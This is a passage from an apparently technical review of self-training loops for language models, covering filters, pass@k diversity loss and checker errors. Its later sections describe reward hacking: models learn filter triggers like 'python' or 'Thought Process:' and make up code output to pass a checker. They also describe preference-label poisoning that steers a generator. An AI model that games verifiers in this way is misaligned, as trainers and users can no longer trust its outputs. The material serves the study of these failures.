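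The same experiments show how far training remained from the optimum. A model that always solved every problem the base model can solve within 256 attempts would have a pass@1 equal to the base model's pass@256. Models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms fell 42.6 to 43.9 points short of this on held-out problems from the training source. Real training can therefore produce a policy that covers fewer problems than the base model and is still far from maximizing reward. This combination cannot occur in the exact theory, because no exact round lowers the probability of the best answer.

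Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already near 100%. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

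They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. These counts are noisy, since a problem with a success rate of 0.2% fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight current samples were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

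Training on failures can work because a negative reward makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. A filtering loop can't do this because it discards wrong answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that the model produces no successful examples for the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues that a curriculum can take a model past the base model's limits.

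Much of the loss may come from training too long. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on the two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Even so, training usually stops well before a model has only one way to solve a problem. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped a model's solutions to 50 training prompts by structure and found that they converged on a few rigid patterns.

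### Why ReST-EM's results look better

ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. Their loop differed from the reinforcement learning runs in ways that should protect rare answers. It ran for at most three rounds, drew at least 32 samples per problem, limited how many solutions it kept for each problem, and started each round of fine-tuning from the original model.

The tests differed too. Yue and colleagues usually saw the base model overtake the trained one only at tens or hundreds of samples, so a comparison at smaller k can miss the loss. They also sampled at temperature 0.6 in their main tests, whereas Singh and colleagues used 1.0. A low temperature reduces the variety of a model's outputs, which probably hurts a trained model more than a base model at large k because the trained model's outputs are already less varied.

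The choice of baseline also matters. Singh and colleagues compared their model with a pretrained one, so part of the gain may come from learning the task's format. The version of ReST-EM that Zeng and colleagues ran had a pass@32 0.8 points lower on MATH and 1.4 points higher on GSM8K than a model already fine-tuned on the original solutions. A short loop that restarts each time therefore seems to lose little within a few dozen attempts. It is uncertain whether it also keeps answers that appear once in several hundred attempts.

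### Sampling more, and sampling differently

The most direct remedy is to draw more samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability p, a trainer needs about 3/p samples, or 300 for a 1% answer and 3,000 for a 0.1% answer. Drawing that many for every problem would waste most of them, so a trainer can stop early on easy problems and keep sampling on hard ones. Finding one correct answer takes two attempts on average if the model is right half the time, and 100 if it is right 1% of the time.

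ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem limits the influence of easy problems, but it can also remove rare solutions to them. Suppose all 32 samples are correct and 5% of the model's solutions use an unusual method. The batch contains that method 81% of the time, but ten solutions chosen at random from the batch include it only 40% of the time. Choosing ten solutions that differ from one another would avoid much of this loss.

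A stricter version of the cap stops training on problems the model already solves. Chen and colleagues tried this with a reinforcement learning method that gives wrong answers extra influence. When they skipped problems with at least six correct answers out of eight, pass@256 on Minerva rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, close to the base model's 80.9%. Pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 35.0%, so the choice depends on whether users will sample once or many times.

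Raising the temperature makes rare answers more common in the batch. At a temperature of 1.5, the base model in the example answers D 3.3% of the time, and a batch of 50 misses it 19% of the time instead of 61%. The trainer then has to correct the weights, or the new model will learn the flatter distribution.

Higher temperatures made STaR's models worse because they made correct answers with wrong reasoning more common. Zelikman and colleagues add that drawing ten samples takes about ten times as long as drawing one.

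The best temperature may depend on how good the model is. B-STaR's automatic procedure chose 0.5 in the first round and 1.1 by the fifth. Zeng and colleagues explain that a weak model needs a low temperature to get enough answers right, while a stronger one needs more variety. Adjusting only the temperature raised accuracy from 46.8% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 23.2% to 25.0% on MATH. Adjusting only the reward threshold gave 49.1% and 24.6%.

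All of these methods work best before an answer disappears. Zhou draws eight samples from the base model for each prompt and, if none is correct, replaces the usual GRPO update on that prompt with a KL penalty toward the base model. This improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO. Both this method and training only on failures avoid making the model more confident on hard problems before it has found a correct answer, although the two approaches seem to contradict each other.

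A KL penalty can't easily restore an answer that is already lost, because trainers usually estimate the penalty from the current model's samples, which no longer contain it. A weak penalty also doesn't guarantee diversity. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Samples from the base model can still contain the lost answer, so a trainer can store the correct ones from the first round and add them to every later training set.

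## What the loop maximizes when the filter is wrong

The theorems about where the loop ends apply to the score the filter uses, whether or not that score is what its designers intended. Suppose an output deserves the weight v(y), but the filter overrates it by a factor b(y), so that w(y) = v(y)·b(y). After t exact rounds,

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) · v(y)^t · b(y)^t

Over repeated rounds, the filter's error is raised to the same power as the output's true merit. If the filter overrates an output by 10%, that output becomes 1.1 times more likely each round relative to accurately rated outputs of equal merit. This compounds to a factor of 2.6 after ten rounds and 117 after fifty.

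We can see this in the running example by adding a fifth answer, E, and taking its 1% from A. E's correct reward is 3, the same as C's, but the filter scores it 4.5.

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | E | Mean score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 2.77 | 2.58 |
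| 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 3.45 | 2.99 |
| 10 | <0.001 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 4.22 | 3.20 |

E becomes the dominant answer, exactly as it would if its true reward were 4.5. With an accurate score, D would reach 63% by the tenth round and E would be at 3.5%. The true reward peaks in the ninth round and then falls toward 3, while the score keeps rising toward 4.5.

A smaller error can affect the results for many rounds even if it doesn't change the limit. If the filter scored E at 3.9, the loop would still converge to D, but after ten rounds E would be 78% as common as D, compared with 6% under an accurate score. The classifier's uneven confidence in the CIFAR-10 experiment is an error of this kind.

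### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A filter that checks only final answers gives full weight to bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples of this from STaR's correct answers to commonsense questions. For a question about where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel has run up to its home, the model's rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs, and its answer was "tree". Other rationales just restated the question. In runs where the model was shown some hints during training, one rationale supported "airport" but ended with the hinted answer, "train station".

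More such rationales get through when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are correct, so the filter keeps 52 of every 100 rationales, and 12 of those 52, or 23%, are bad. On yes-or-no questions, the share is 43%. In STaR's addition task, by contrast, wrong working nearly always led to a wrong sum. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem for tasks where chance performance is high.

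Hints let more faulty reasoning through the filter, because a model that has been given the answer can state it after any argument, valid or not. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that STaR's rationalization step, which provides the answer as a hint, substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

### When errors fade and when they spread

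Whether bad reasoning dies out depends on what the model learns from it. If the model learns a general habit, the filter weights that habit by its pass rate over many questions. In the five-option example, sound reasoning always passes and guessing passes 20% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by five. The share of bad rationales in the training data falls from 23% to 6% and then to 1%. RL-STaR proves a similar effect for single steps, where wrong steps fade.

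If the model instead memorizes a rationale for each question, a bad rationale that reached the right answer passes the filter every time, and the share stays at 23%. Rationales that restate the question are also hard to filter out if the model writes them only when it already knows the answer, because they then pass as often as sound arguments.

The same reasoning applies when the filter misjudges the answer itself. Suppose the base model is right 20% of the time, and the filter accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the filter's errors are random and independent between rounds, each round triples the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy rises from 20% to 43%, 69%, 87% and then 95%. If the filter makes the same errors every round, accuracy rises to 43% in the first round and stays there.

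*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding rule for GRPO with random checker errors. Wrong answers disappear if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and become dominant if it does the reverse. When the model was trained on Python problems with artificial noise, training switched between improving and worsening it at the predicted point. The speed depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates in GRPO, but on their ratio in the exact filtering loop. In that loop, a filter that accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones therefore improves the policy as much per round as one that accepts 90% and 30%, though it needs three times as many samples. Judged by the ratio, accepting wrong answers is usually more harmful than rejecting correct ones.

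Unit tests for code make the persistent kind of error, since a wrong program that passes a weak test will pass it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, using either their original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred stricter ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the programs that passed them but failed the stricter tests were actually wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow over 400 steps, and on new tasks the two models ended only 0.2 points apart. This is roughly what the exact theory predicts for a persistent error in a right-or-wrong filter, although the training method was different and the run was short.

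An error in the filter spreads if it lets some habit of the model pass more often than honest attempts do. Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time, and the filter accepts any answer containing a certain word. If one answer in a thousand contains the word at first, and the trainer pools the kept answers from all prompts, the ratio of answers with the word to answers without it grows by a factor of 1.67 each round. Answers with the word become the majority in the fourteenth round. A real model's honest attempts would also improve over these rounds, which would slow the spread.

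Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such filters for an arithmetic task. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy collapsed. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still got most of the arithmetic right, but it stopped improving early because almost every answer passed. Accuracy could collapse even when the error rate was very low at the start. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives final accuracies of 0.6% for "python" and 64.3% for "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. It also reports that a trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers, as one would expect if real attempts at the arithmetic passed more often than that.

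These triggers were artificial, but ordinary judges have triggers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a language model served as the judge during training, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

### Lucky outcomes

An agent's result often depends partly on chance, so a single good result can come from a bad decision. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in a game for question-answering agents. One agent passed each question to two others, which could search Wikipedia or a medical database, answer from memory, or mark an answer as uncertain. The reward was the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search.

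When the reward includes a penalty for searching, a correct guess gets the highest possible score. Suppose the penalty is 0.1, a search leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and a guess is right 30% of the time. Searching scores 0.8 on average and guessing 0.3, but a correct guess scores 1 and a successful search only 0.9. If the trainer keeps the highest-scoring attempt and ten of the attempts were guesses, it will keep a guess 97% of the time. Repeating this would train the agents to stop searching.

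Selecting the top outcome causes the problem. A filter that kept every correct answer, regardless of the effort it took, would weight each strategy by its success rate, so the ratio of searching to guessing would triple each round. Cutoffs that only successful gambles can pass also favor risk, as do weights that rise steeply with reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore select in two stages. They run the game several times for each question and group the runs by their sequence of actions, such as ask, search, answer. They choose the sequence with the highest average reward, provided that average is above a threshold, and then train on the best single run within it. In the example, this would choose searching, because its average reward of 0.8 is higher than 0.3.

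A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way became better at deciding when to search and at expressing uncertainty, including on two sets of questions it had not trained on. However, a sequence can still have a high average by luck. If it occurs in only one run, its average is that run's reward, so a single correct guess could get it selected. Requiring several runs per sequence would reduce this risk but take more samples.

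### Selection by people with other aims

When users select the training data, some of them may want the model to fail. Wei and Zhang suppose that a fraction φ of selections follows a hostile reward r̃ instead of the ordinary users' reward r. If each user chooses from many samples, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · [(1 − φ) e^{r(y)} / E_t[e^r] + φ e^{r̃(y)} / E_t[e^{r̃}]]

Multiplying by e^r and averaging gives the change in ordinary users' mean e^r over one round:

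(1 − φ) Var_t(e^r) / E_t[e^r] + φ Cov_t(e^r, e^{r̃}) / E_t[e^{r̃}]

The first term is never negative. The second has the same sign as the covariance, which is positive if outputs that score well with one group tend to score well with the other. In that case the hostile selections can't prevent improvement. If the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, but the mean may still rise if φ is small.

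Suppose hostile users rank the four answers in reverse, giving A a reward of 4 and D a reward of 1. In the first round, the mean of e^r still rises unless hostile users make more than 76% of the selections. If they make 20% of the selections in every round, the loop settles at about 83% D and 17% A. The hostile users' favorite answer then gets a slightly smaller share of the outputs than their share of the selections, and B and C, which would be acceptable compromises, disappear.

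Ordinary users fared much worse in the experiments. Wei and Zhang trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 with a reward that ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first. With unaltered labels, the model produced more and more airplanes. When an attacker flipped a carefully chosen 20% of the preference labels, the model produced mostly the three lowest-ranked classes. Flipping a random 20% did less damage, and the most popular classes stayed fairly common, although results varied a lot between runs.

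The use of a learned reward model is one likely reason for the gap between theory and experiment. In the formula, hostile users control only their own selections, but a reward model trained on the flipped labels can learn the wrong overall ranking and apply it to every image. The images still looked good, so a check of picture quality would not have revealed the attack.

Adding real photographs to the training data brought the class proportions back toward those of the original dataset, but did not move the model toward what ordinary users preferred. Correcting what the filter selects for requires better labels, but Wei and Zhang warn that discarding unusual labels could also remove the honest preferences of minority groups.

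### How accurate a filter must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give an exact threshold for one round of filtering in a simple setting, where a linear classifier learns two classes from labels that another model produced. Let p be the share of wrong labels before filtering, φ now the chance that the filter keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if p is below

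p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

When the fraction of wrong labels exceeds p*, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Staying below p* requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones among those the filter keeps. If the filter keeps every correct label and half of the wrong ones, p* is two-thirds, compared with half when there is no filter.

Feng and colleagues then trained transformers to calculate eigenvalues of small matrices using answers from a model that was right about 20% of the time. Without filtering, even 10 million examples produced a worse model than the one that generated them. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. The new model became more accurate than the old one at a p* of about 0.65, where the filter still let through roughly 54% of wrong answers. For a model this inaccurate, the formula would have required a filter that let through at most 25%. A weaker filter may be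 enough on real tasks because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while a wrong label in a two-class problem is always the same.

A model's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it filters. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but when it selected among Llama-2's summaries, it did about as well as random selection. Llama-2 did better by selecting the summaries to which it gave the highest probability. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring p* on a sample before training.

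A filter that improves the model at first may make it worse in later rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear regression whose filter accepts data points close to its own estimate of the true line. With enough data in later rounds, the model converges to the filter's estimate, and the filter's strictness affects only how fast it converges. Suppose the true value is 0, the filter's estimate is 1, the model starts at −3, and each round halves its distance to the filter's estimate. The model moves to −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then grows toward 1.

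A fixed filter keeps having an effect here because each new model is a line plus fresh random noise. The model can't represent the trimmed data exactly, so some of its samples again fall outside the filter's limits.

Yi and colleagues also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. With a filter trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator's FID (lower is better) reached 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker filters, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

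Real checkers vary widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Accuracy also depends on the model being checked. One judge without access to reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A trainer who measures the filter once, on the base model, may therefore overestimate its accuracy in later rounds.

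### When the checker is almost exact

There is less reason to limit the loop's optimization when the checker is more accurate. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A loop that maximizes Lean's acceptance rate converges to a model that always gives a valid proof of the stated theorem, which is what the trainer wants. A penalty that keeps the model near its original success rate would only make it fail more often. The model may still stop producing some unusual proofs, but the loop doesn't reward invalid ones.

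Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements that are trivially true and others that nobody could prove. In a system that translates ordinary answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Even so, training a model with majority answers checked by this system worked about as well as training it with the true answers. For one model, the average scores were 35.40 with the checked answers and 35.56 with the true ones.

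If people write the statements before training, a mistake in one usually wastes that problem or rewards a trivial proof of it. But when the model writes the statements too, trivially true ones would pass the filter every time, and the loop would make them more common, as it did with the word "python".
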